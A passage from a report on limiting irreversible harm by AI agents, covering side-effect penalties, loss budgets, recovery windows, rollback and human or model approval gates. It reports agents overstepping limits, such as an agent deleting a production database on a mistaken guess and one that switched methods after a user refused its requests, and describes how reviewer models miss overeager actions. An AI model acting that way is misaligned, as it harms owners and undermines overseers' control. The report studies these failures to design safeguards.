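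In Krakovna and colleagues' box grid, an agent with no penalty scored 0, and agents with relative reachability or AUP scored close to 1. Turner and colleagues tested five small grids in 2019. AUP with the stepwise comparison avoided the side effect in all five. The original form of relative reachability, which used never having acted as its baseline, failed in two. Five random auxiliary goals were enough for AUP to protect the box. When $\lambda$ was above 1, the AUP agent never finished its task.

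These agents had advantages that a deployed agent would lack. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of $\beta$ for each penalty in each grid and kept the best. Both groups also scored their agents only after thousands of practice episodes, in which ruining a box did no real harm.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test that extends Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. It noted that both measures needed further research before they could work in such large, changeable environments. In 2020 Turner and colleagues ran AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration. They measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cells unrelated to its task.

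| Task | Side effects as a share of those without a penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---:|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

Turner and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.1 during training, which is the reverse of graduated friction. They wanted the agent to learn the task first, because an agent that faces a large penalty from the start may settle on doing nothing. They acknowledge that an AUP agent can still make serious mistakes during training. The method shapes how the trained agent behaves but does little to protect the environment while the agent is learning.

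### Making irreversible states the worst outcome

*When to Ask for Help* sets a cruder price. Its algorithm, PAINT, gives every irreversible state a reward of $R_{\min}-\epsilon$, slightly below the worst reward the task can produce. An agent in such a state cannot leave without help, so it would collect that reward forever, and the value of entering is

$$\frac{R_{\min}-\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If rewards run from 0 to 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, entering is worth −10, while complete failure among reversible states is worth 0.

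PAINT learns which states are irreversible from a small number of human labels, as described earlier. A classifier estimates the chance that the current state is reversible, and the agent asks for a reset when that estimate falls below 0.5. The person who resets the environment also labels the latest run. In a maze, PAINT needed about 3,260 labels, while two earlier methods needed 200,000, one for each step. In two simulated robot tasks, where the robot could put an object beyond its own reach, PAINT needed 80 and 124 resets, or roughly one for every 25,000 steps. The agent asked for resets less often as training went on, so this friction eased without a preset schedule.

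Like Eysenbach and colleagues' agent, PAINT treats every permanent harm as equally bad. The method also assumes that the best way to do the job never involves an irreversible step, which rules out sending an email. And its guarantee depends heavily on the classifier. If the estimated chance is never wrong by more than $\delta$, the agent loses at most

$$\frac{2\delta\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min}+\epsilon)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

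compared with the best policy. With the numbers above and an error of only one percentage point, this comes to 220, although a perfect agent could earn no more than 100. The guarantee therefore says nothing useful until the classifier is extremely accurate, and in a new environment it starts with no labels at all.

### Penalties for language-model agents

Nobody can compute exact values for every goal of a language-model agent, so Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace them with scores from other models. The agent proposes several actions, including a cautious default $a_0$, and rates the usefulness $U(s,a)$ of each. Smaller models then give each action scores $q_i(s,a)$ for qualities such as honesty and avoiding harm. The system chooses the action with the highest

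$$U(s,a)-\lambda_t\sum_i\big|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\big|,$$

and then adjusts the price:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha).$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the harm observed, from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ is the average harm the owner will tolerate, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustments. If $\alpha$ is 0.05 and $\eta$ is 0.1, each harmless action lowers $\lambda$ by 0.005 and a full violation raises it by 0.095, enough to cancel the effect of 19 harmless actions.

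Overman and Bayati tried this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures with labels for unethical acts. In 100-step runs of one game, an agent with no penalty had a violation rate of 21.5% and an average reward of 54. With a target of 10%, the rate was 10.9% and the reward 49. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2% and the reward 39.5, not much better than the 35 earned by always choosing the default.

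Those runs started with $\lambda=0$, so the agent faced no friction on its first step. The theory shows what a higher start would buy. Let $\bar\lambda$ be a price at which the agent always chooses the harmless default. Over the first $T$ steps, average harm is at most

$$\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{T}.$$

If $\bar\lambda$ is 1 and $\eta$ is 0.1, starting at 0 allows up to 11 violations beyond the target rate, and starting at 1 allows only one.

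This method is close to graduated friction, but it would need changes to protect a database. Harmless actions of any kind lower $\lambda$, so an agent could reduce the penalty for deleting a volume by editing web pages. Each kind of resource would need its own coefficient. A harder problem is that the penalty rises only after harm, and Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes than to controlling a long-run rate.

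Attempts to build penalties into a language model's training are less encouraging. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, trained small models on simulated office tools. Before training, one model took 94 destructive actions without confirmation in 498 tasks. Training on examples of correct behaviour eliminated these actions, and further training against specific bad actions worked no better than training on more good examples. The model had also partly tied the habit of asking for confirmation to the names of particular tools, and it lost much of that habit when given unfamiliar tools, as an agent new to an environment would be.

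A penalty can also teach a model to avoid something useful. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) reports that a small penalty for looking up safety rules, intended to make a model consult them selectively, led it to stop consulting them altogether. A designer who penalizes deletions should therefore avoid penalizing backup checks. Most owners cannot retrain the model they use, so they would have to apply a penalty when the agent selects an action, as Overman and Bayati do, or when the action reaches the system.

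### When the agent's own estimate is wrong

Turner and colleagues interpret $\lambda$ loosely as the designer's belief about how far the reward might be wrong. A graduated version would also let it depend on how little the agent knows about the environment:

$$\lambda(a,H)=\lambda_{\min}+\kappa\,u(a,H).$$

As before, $H$ is the evidence about the agent's environment model. $u(a,H)$ is the remaining uncertainty about what action $a$ affects, and $\kappa$ sets how much that uncertainty raises the coefficient. If $\lambda_{\min}$ is 1 and $\kappa$ is 9, the coefficient falls from 10 to 1.9 as $u$ falls from 1 to 0.1.

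This would not have saved PocketOS's database. By its own account, the agent guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Its predicted side effect was therefore close to zero, and multiplying that by ten makes almost no difference. Raising the coefficient further would not help, because the penalty depends on the agent's mistaken prediction.

The original method has the same weakness. Krakovna and colleagues' agent starts by assuming that it cannot reach any state from any other, and learns otherwise only from moves it has seen. In the four-by-four room, the method would therefore charge a new agent 1/16 for pushing the box into the corner and the same for pushing it along the wall. The charges would be corrected to 3/16 and 0 only after the agent had seen the box move. In an environment with a million states, the first charge for any change would be one millionth.

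Language models start with far more general knowledge, but they predict side effects poorly. Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026), in *GlobeBench*, showed 20 models the record of a session and asked them to predict the environment's response to the next action. On average, the models succeeded 43.49% of the time when the action changed nothing, and 5.10% of the time when it changed something not named in the action. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 49.57% of all items. A single wrong value fails an answer, refusals count as failures, and most of the items with unnamed changes come from long artificial sessions. A penalty could work with less exact predictions than the test requires, but the models did worst on the kind of change that a penalty most needs to catch.

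A faulty model of the environment may go undetected. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) had five language models write formal descriptions of nine simple games, from which a program can calculate reachability. Of 135 descriptions, 134 passed the mechanical checks, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. Some of the rest may be reasonable alternatives that divide the game up differently, but a program would calculate a penalty from any of them without reporting an error.

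One reply is to charge for uncertainty directly, so that the charge does not vanish when the predicted side effect $\hat d(a)$ is zero:

$$\lambda\,\big[\hat d(a)+k\,u(a,H)\big].$$

The confident agent in the earlier example deleted the volume to gain 1 because it expected to lose only 0.1 (a 0.01% chance of losing 1,000). If $k\,u$ is 0.05 until someone has checked which application uses the volume, the charge rises to about 50 and the agent leaves the volume alone. If a check lowers $k\,u$ to 0.0005, the charge falls to 0.6 and the deletion is worthwhile again, so the agent has a reason to check. But $u$ has to reflect which checks have been done, because a wrongly confident agent would also report a low $u$.

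*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) offers another form of pessimism. It gives each action an optimistic recovery cost, for the lowest-cost successful recovery, and a pessimistic one, for the worst way the recovery plan could go. If the pessimistic cost has no acceptable limit, the agent can refer the decision to a person. A snapshot that takes ten minutes to restore but might be corrupt has a low optimistic cost and no finite pessimistic one. But the worst case covers only outcomes in the agent's model, so if the model doesn't include production among the things a deletion could affect, the calculation will leave it out too.

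### Prices set from outside

An owner can avoid relying on the agent's estimates by having a separate system set the charge. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes separate accounts for each agent, the workflow it belongs to, and the company. Before an action takes effect, trusted software identifies its type and charges a cautious estimate of the loss that would remain after any recovery. In the simulations, the actual loss exceeds this estimate in one case in twenty. If the charge would exceed the budget, the software refuses the action or refers it to someone with authority to approve it. If the software cannot identify the action's type, it applies the highest charge among the types the action might belong to.

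Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated 50 purchasing agents at a company willing to risk \$250,000 a day. Each order had to be below \$50,000. When a price alert prompted many agents to buy at once, every order passed its individual check, but the combined exposure averaged 2.4 times the company's limit. With 1,000 agents it was 48 times the limit. With a shared budget and correct prices, exposure stayed within the limit in all 300 runs, but ordinary purchases after a burst had to wait until the budget refilled.

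Incorrect charges undermine the protection. At half the correct charges, 32% of runs exceeded the limit, and the accounts did not show it. At four times the correct charges, agents completed only 5% of the proposed spending, which an owner would soon notice, and this is a good reason to overcharge a new agent. Even correct charges for single actions are not always enough. When a shared event cut average recovery from 75% to 25%, 59% of runs exceeded the limit. The simulation also supplied the range of possible losses, which a real owner would have to estimate.

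Suppose the agent deleting tables in the previous section has a budget of \$1,000 a day and pays the full expected loss from a mistaken deletion, however unlikely it thinks a mistake is. Deleting the stock table costs \$5,550 if only the nightly backup exists, so the agent cannot afford it. With a fresh copy the charge is \$550, which gives the agent a reason to make one first. Deleting the price table costs \$15,250 even with a perfect copy, so it would always need approval. If the agent proves reliable with stock tables, the owner can lower that charge without changing the one for price tables. A quota of one deletion a day would be easier to run, but the agent could use it to delete the price table.

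## Delays and recovery windows

An agent that is penalized for expected losses has a reason to copy a table before deleting it. The owner can also build protections into the system that work regardless of what the agent believes. One is a delay, such as Railway's 48-hour wait. Another is soft deletion, which takes data out of use immediately but keeps it for a while so that someone can restore it. Both create a recovery window, but they reveal mistakes in different ways.

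### Before the effect or after it

Suppose an agent wrongly schedules a customer database for deletion in two days, and the platform keeps the database running until then. Customers lose nothing during those two days, so they don't complain, and only someone who checks the list of pending deletions can catch the mistake. With soft deletion, the application stops working within seconds. This outage is a much stronger warning, because the owner soon hears about it.

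Soft deletion cannot undo a sent message, because the recipient already has it. The "undo send" feature in email programs works by delaying the message for a few seconds before sending it.

Encryption keys show how the two methods can work together. Deleting a key makes everything encrypted with it unreadable. At AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, a key stops working as soon as someone schedules its deletion, but AWS destroys it only after a waiting period, during which the owner can cancel. The wait is 30 days by default and at least 7, according to AWS's *schedule_key_deletion* page. Programs that need the key fail while the owner can still restore it, and the owner can set an alarm for any attempt to use it. However, AWS notes that scheduling a deletion might not immediately affect data keys, the secondary keys that encrypt the data itself. A program that has already unlocked its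 data key may run normally until after the waiting period ends, when it is too late to restore the deleted key.

AWS also lets an administrator restrict which waiting periods a user may choose. An owner could use this to require a 30-day wait for new agents and allow a 7-day wait for those with a good track record. The 7-day minimum would act as an authority ceiling.

Microsoft uses soft deletion for its key vaults, which store keys and passwords. It keeps a deleted vault for 90 days by default, and the owner can choose any period from 7 to 90 days. However, someone with enough permission can normally purge the vault, or delete it permanently, before that period ends. An agent tidying up with a powerful token might delete a vault and then purge it. A setting called purge protection, which is off by default, prevents purging until the period ends. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault recovery management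 with soft delete and purge protection* explains that once the setting is on, nobody, including Microsoft, can override it or turn it off.

Such a strong lock also obstructs legitimate work. Nobody can reuse a deleted vault's name until the period ends, which would hinder an agent that rebuilds a test system under the same name every day. The owner cannot change the period after setting it, even to shorten it as the agent proves reliable.

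### What has to happen during the window

A recovery window prevents damage only if evidence of the mistake appears before it closes and someone, or some program, acts on that evidence. Let $G(W)$ be the chance that evidence appears within a window of length $W$, and $m$ the chance that somebody then acts in time. The share of mistakes caught is

$$d_W=m\,G(W).$$

Suppose $m$ is 80% and an agent soft-deletes a table with a 48-hour window. If a live application reads the table every minute, evidence of a mistake appears almost immediately and the catch rate is 80%. If only a monthly report uses the table, the report has about a 7% chance of running within the window, and the catch rate is about 5%. In the monthly-report case, if the window costs \$20 in lost time and a mistake costs \$5,000, the window is worth having only when the agent is wrong more than 7.5% of the time. A 30-day window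 would restore the catch rate to 80%.

The right length for a delay or recovery window depends on how often people use the thing at risk and when they are at work. A 48-hour window that opens on a Friday evening, for example, closes before Monday. The agent's record is more useful for deciding whether a delay is needed at all than for setting its length.

The agent may be poor at catching its own errors during a recovery window. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, evidence against the error had appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The median error entered 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap before it produced a visible failure was 67% of the run's length. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the sample excludes runs in which an agent noticed its error and recovered.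 They are still a good reason to have someone other than the agent check for errors during the window.

Banks can guard against fraud by holding a customer's first payment to a new payee for some hours and sending later payments at once. This cooling-off period applies to each new payee, however long the customer has had the account. It helps only if the customer hears about the payment through a channel the fraudster does not control. An agent's owner could likewise hold its first payment to each supplier and send the alert to an address the agent cannot access.

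### Releasing a change in stages

Sometimes evidence of a problem appears only after an action takes effect, as with a message to customers. Software companies handle this with staged rollouts, releasing a new version to a few users and watching for problems before releasing it to more.

Suppose an agent has to email a new price to 1,000 customers, and the price is wrong. Each recipient has a 5% chance of reporting the error within a day. The agent sends 10 messages, then 100, then the remaining 890, waiting a day between batches and stopping if anyone reports a problem. On average, 73 customers receive the wrong price. If the agent sent the same three batches without pausing, all 1,000 would receive it.

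Staging only works for actions that can be divided into parts. The owner of a volume can't test its deletion by deleting 1% of it, but can disconnect applications from it one at a time.

### Undoing a series of actions

Many tasks change several systems, and no single snapshot covers them all. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, adapted for AI agents. A saga divides a long task into steps $T_1,\dots,T_n$ and pairs each step with a compensating action $C_i$ that reverses or makes up for it. If step $j$ fails, the system runs

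$$C_{j-1},\;C_{j-2},\;\dots,\;C_1.$$

An agent might book a flight and a hotel and then find that there are no trains. It would cancel the hotel first and then the flight, because later steps may depend on earlier ones, and it would pay any fees. Until the cancellations go through, other people can see the bookings and act on them.

Chang and Geng tested language models on four planning problems in March 2025. In one, friends had to collect passengers and run errands before a wedding, and an accident at 1:00 p.m. tripled travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver leaving for the airport at 1:05, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. An agent that loses track of its past actions like this cannot reliably undo them, so Chang and Geng's system, SagaLLM, records them in a separate log. The paper describes how the log would help but does not measure how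 often the system succeeds in undoing actions, and the test involved no live systems.

In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could undo completed steps when a later step failed. RAC records every tool call. When a call fails, it retries or looks for an alternative, and if neither works, it runs compensating actions to undo the earlier calls. In the hardest test, an agent booked flights for three people. The third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs, and a modified version of SagaLLM succeeded in one. Agents without a compensation system failed every time, even when their instructions told them to clean up. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every system failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but the failures show that an undo command for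 every step does not guarantee a clean result.

Compensation can also become excessive. In another test, which had no solution, Perera and colleagues removed the limits on SagaLLM, and it performed about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped. RAC's default is also worrying, because if it cannot find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. For a new agent, the opposite default is much safer, as in Waghmare and Sufi's registry, which treats an unknown tool as irreversible.

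*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that repair faults in cloud systems and can undo their own failed repairs. STRATUS records the state of the system, runs up to 20 commands, and compares the severity of the fault before and after. The severity score is a weighted sum of alerts, broken service commitments and lost capacity. STRATUS keeps the repair if the score has not risen and otherwise undoes every step. In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade raises the score from 15 to 22 partway through but lowers it to 11 by the end, so STRATUS keeps it. A faulty version of the software raises the score from 15 to 30, so STRATUS restores the earlier state.

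With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems in simulated cloud systems when it undid failed attempts before retrying. It solved 3 when it retried without undoing them, and 2 when it had only one attempt. The sample is small, but the gap suggests that undo, besides limiting damage, helps an agent by letting it retry from a clean start.

STRATUS either refuses commands it cannot undo or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. This protects against some serious losses that the severity score would miss. Removing an archive that no live service reads would trigger no alert, so STRATUS would keep the change, but the file would still be on the backup volume. The score also does not account for harm to customers during a failed repair. They may lose orders while the severity is at 30, even if it later returns to 15.

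Chen and colleagues' guarantee assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time. When several work at once, undoing one agent's actions must not erase another's. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) suggests giving each task an identifier that every system records with each change. The software managing the agents could then reverse only that task's changes, using snapshots where a system keeps old versions and compensating actions where it does not. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires explicit authorisation before any action that has no compensation. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

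A system that can undo its work must decide how far back to go. Zhai and colleagues tested this in simulated tasks where the user changed a requirement partway through. One method went back to just before the earliest action that conflicted with the new requirement, and another undid everything and started again. The results scored 3.07 and 3.17 respectively on a five-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance. The first method discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for the second. An average below one means that the conflicting action was usually the latest one, however, and fixing a mistake that surfaced later would mean discarding more steps.

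### When undo works but the agent does not learn

Sorstkins and colleagues compared undoing mistakes (rollback) with penalising them, but tested only two small simulated environments, the 48-square cliff walk described earlier and a taxi on a five-by-five grid. In the cliff walk, rollback alone prevented as many falls as their full method and improved the total reward by 56%. Penalising actions that seemed hard to reverse, without rollback, did slightly worse than ordinary learning in both environments.

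In the taxi game, rollback alone cut illegal actions from about 110 per trip to 0.03. But the program also performed about 110 rollbacks per trip, so the agent apparently kept making the same mistakes and the program kept undoing them. An owner who counted only lasting damage would think this agent had become careful. A track record should therefore include cancelled and reversed actions.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points to a similar problem in language-model agents. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. After recovering a deleted database, an owner should therefore find out why the agent deleted it before letting the agent continue.

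### The 90-day example with a snapshot

Suppose the system in the 90-day example takes a snapshot before each of the agent's eight daily irreversible actions, and that this cuts the loss from a mistake from \$5,000 to \$500. With the formula from the section on reversibility, the \$500 could consist of \$200 in harm that restoring will not undo, \$50 for the restore, and a 5% chance that the restore fails and costs another \$5,000:

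$$L=200+50+0.05\times 5{,}000=500.$$

This raises the review threshold from 0.44% to 4.4%. That is above even the new agent's 2% error rate, so human review always costs more than it saves. The table gives the total cost over 90 days with the same reviewer, including \$1 for each snapshot.

| Policy with snapshots | Agent that learns | Agent that does not learn |
|---|---:|---:|
| No review | \$1,900 | \$7,900 |
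| Review for all 90 days | \$15,200 | \$15,800 |
| Review for the first 22 days | \$4,600 | \$9,900 |

Without snapshots, the cheapest of these policies cost \$7,000 for the agent that learned and \$21,600 for the one that did not, and the owner had to work out which agent they had. With snapshots, skipping review was cheapest for both. Good recovery therefore saves money and makes judging the agent correctly less urgent.

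This conclusion depends on the restore working. If it works only half the time, the expected loss is \$2,750 and the threshold falls to 0.81%, so the learning agent needs review for about 13 days. Review is unnecessary from the first day only if restores succeed at least 83% of the time, which an owner who has never tried one has little basis for assuming.

### Mistakes that outlast the window

A snapshot gives little protection if the mistake it guards against can also destroy it. At PocketOS, the deletion seemed at first to have destroyed the backups too. If one mistake in five also destroyed the snapshot, the expected loss in the example would rise to \$1,450, and review would be worthwhile for about the first four days. The agent's credentials should therefore never allow it to delete recovery copies or shorten how long the system keeps them.

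Snapshots also become less useful as they age, because restoring an old one discards everything people have done since. If an error goes unnoticed for long enough, it can end up in every snapshot. Suppose an agent begins to corrupt customer addresses on a Monday and the company keeps seven daily snapshots. If nobody notices until the Tuesday of the following week, all seven may contain corrupted addresses. Keeping an occasional snapshot for several months would preserve a clean copy at little cost.

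Restoring data cannot undo a disclosure, such as a leaked list of patients. The only useful window is before the message is sent, so messages that contain sensitive data need either approval or a delay that includes a check.

Urgent work needs a way around the delay. An agent that must replace a failing disk cannot wait 48 hours, and a company may have to erase someone's data by a legal deadline. A person should be able to shorten the wait in such cases, but the agent should not, because an agent that has misunderstood the system may mistakenly report an emergency.

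## Approval by people and by models

A delay gives someone the chance to stop a mistaken action, but the action goes ahead if nobody looks. An approval gate, a common form of friction on today's agents, blocks the action until a person or model approves it. The gate works only if the approver reads the request and can tell what the action will do.

### From proposal to decision

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance for companies that build agents, describes a gate that works roughly like this:

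1. The agent proposes an action with its exact details, such as the identifier of the volume it wants to delete.
2. Software outside the agent sorts the proposal by risk. Reading goes ahead, low-risk changes need one approver, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval.
3. If the action needs approval, the software pauses the agent, saves the evidence and notifies the approver.
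4. The approver agrees or refuses. If nobody answers in time, the request passes to someone else or the software blocks the action.
5. The software records who decided, what they decided and when.

AWS wants the final decision in step 2 to follow fixed rules, because misleading text that the agent has read could also influence a language model that sorts the agent's requests.

Many products also let the approver approve all similar future requests at once. AWS accepts this for routine work if each grant names a specific command or resource and someone can revoke it. High-risk actions should not qualify, or the approver should have to reconfirm the grant at set intervals.

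Refusals can be ambiguous too. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued with another method. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected the limit they had tried to set. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For deletions, ruling out the whole approach should be the default, because an owner who refuses to let an agent delete a volume wants to keep it, whichever command the agent would use.

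### What the approver needs to see

If Railway had asked Crane to approve the deletion at PocketOS but had shown him only the volume's name, he might well have agreed, because the staging volume had the same name. To make the request useful, Railway would have needed to tell him that the live application was using the volume, that it belonged to production and not to the agent's task, that the deletion would take effect immediately, and that the newest backup he could restore was three months old.

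Prompts often leave out such facts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review was a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

Some products add a plain-language explanation. Tencent's coding agent does this for complicated commands, according to a case study in the Singapore government's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026). In the example, the user reads that the command will back up a database without changing the original. The explanation helps only if it is true. At PocketOS, Crane would have read that the deletion affected only staging if the explanation had been based on the agent's beliefs. The facts about the target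 should therefore come from the platform that holds it.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much people's decisions improve when they see more information. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

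The 80 participants were unpaid volunteers. Each used one of four prompt designs to judge 12 requests, half of them forbidden.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
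| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice scenario, the last design showed that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. Participants had to decide whether this broke the rule. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from arranging those facts could be due to chance. The last design did no better than the log when the violation depended on a chain of several steps.

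Even with the best design, people approved about a quarter of the forbidden requests. The reviewer in the 90-day example caught 90% of mistakes, which looks optimistic given this result. Half the requests in the experiment were bad, and people who see one bad request in fifty will probably be less alert.

### How people use the prompts they get

Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show that users have stopped reading the prompts. If 2% of an agent's requests are mistakes, a perfect reviewer would accept 98% of them.

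People's reports about their own behavior are more informative. Among the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share could be higher because people may be reluctant to admit this. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests all looked alike. Psychologists call this habituation, and people who work with agents call it approval fatigue.

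Many users switch approval prompts off as they gain experience. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

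Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how users oversee agents. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, stressing that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often.

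The interruption data can't settle this. Experienced users may interrupt more because they set harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented damage, but the figures don't count them separately. Fewer interventions can also be a good sign. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

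For irreversible actions, the dispute matters less than it seems. Watching an agent and interrupting it works when a mistake unfolds slowly or is reversible. The deletion at PocketOS was a single request, so even an attentive user would have had no chance to interrupt it before it finished.

### Rules set in advance

If people tire of deciding case by case, they could decide once and let software apply their rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet or reading private messages, went beyond them.

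One group of 34 participants approved or refused each of the 18 actions. For a second group of 44, a model had reviewed the actions in advance. It let eight through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that overstepped. The third group, of 35, first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fit no category and ran automatically.

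Standing rules gave the weakest protection. Participants who approved every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, those with model review blocked 53.9%, and those with rules blocked about 40%. After adjustment, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved every action. It also blocked 14.5 points less than the model review group, but that difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

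The rules seldom determined whether an action went ahead, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Most of the overreaching actions therefore came back to them as prompts, and they approved two thirds of those prompts. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, participants had approved 133, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

Choosing "ask" was reasonable because spending, sending and deleting each covered both necessary and unnecessary actions. A "never delete" rule would have stopped part of the assigned work. As with the three database tables, the type of action was too crude a basis for a decision. The 16 "never" rules served as authority ceilings, as intended, and blocked 31 overreaching actions without anyone having to read a prompt.

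This group's high approval rate is harder to explain. The people most likely to refuse may have chosen "never" and so not seen the prompt, which would raise the approval rate among the rest. But this can't be the whole explanation, because more overreach went through in total. People who had set rules may have felt already protected by them, but the experiment did not test this.

The study provides limited evidence about deleted databases because nothing real was at stake. Assignment was also not fully random, since late recruits all joined the rules group. In addition, people sometimes welcome an action outside the task, and most people in every group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. The request to delete the timesheet is a better guide to permanent mistakes. About 35% of the people asked to approve every action agreed to the deletion, compared with 59% of those who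 received the request because of their rules.

The group that saw the most prompts also blocked the most overreach, which doesn't fit easily with the usual claim that frequent prompts make people careless. But a session of about 11 minutes with 18 prompts can't show how someone treats their thousandth prompt. The experiment does show that cutting the number of prompts, here from 18 to about 11, doesn't by itself make people read the rest more carefully.

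### Models as reviewers

A model can also decide whether to approve an action, in place of a person. In Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code, actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project, go ahead without review. Most other actions go to a separate model, which checks what the action would actually do and whether the user authorised it. This model does not see the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. If it refuses an action, it returns a reason and the agent looks for a safer way. After repeated refusals, the system stops the agent and brings in a person.

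The review has two stages. A quick first check blocks when in doubt, and a slower check, in which the model reasons about the case, reconsiders whatever the first flagged. On 10,000 actions by Anthropic's staff, the first check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second cut this to 0.4%, the figure used in the earlier break-even example. It also released some actions the first had rightly stopped, so the share of 52 real overeager actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

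In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

Cursor, the company whose product PocketOS was using, has built a similar reviewer that can open files in the project before deciding, so it can check what a script contains. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption of the user. Some business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. These rates show how little the reviewer disturbs people, but Gomes and McPeak do not report how many dangerous actions it misses.

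Model reviewers may already be better at screening actions than the people they consult. In Yan's experiment, the model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. If the model had refused the actions it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the eleven necessary actions. Anthropic's 17% and Hossain and colleagues' 24% come from different kinds of request, so they don't show that the model is the better judge, only that sending a request to a person isn't automatically safer.

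A model that judges whether an action is authorised may still be poor at catching an agent's honest mistakes about the environment. If the user asked the agent to delete the staging volume and the agent has the wrong identifier, the agent's request looks authorised unless the platform shows which volume the identifier refers to.

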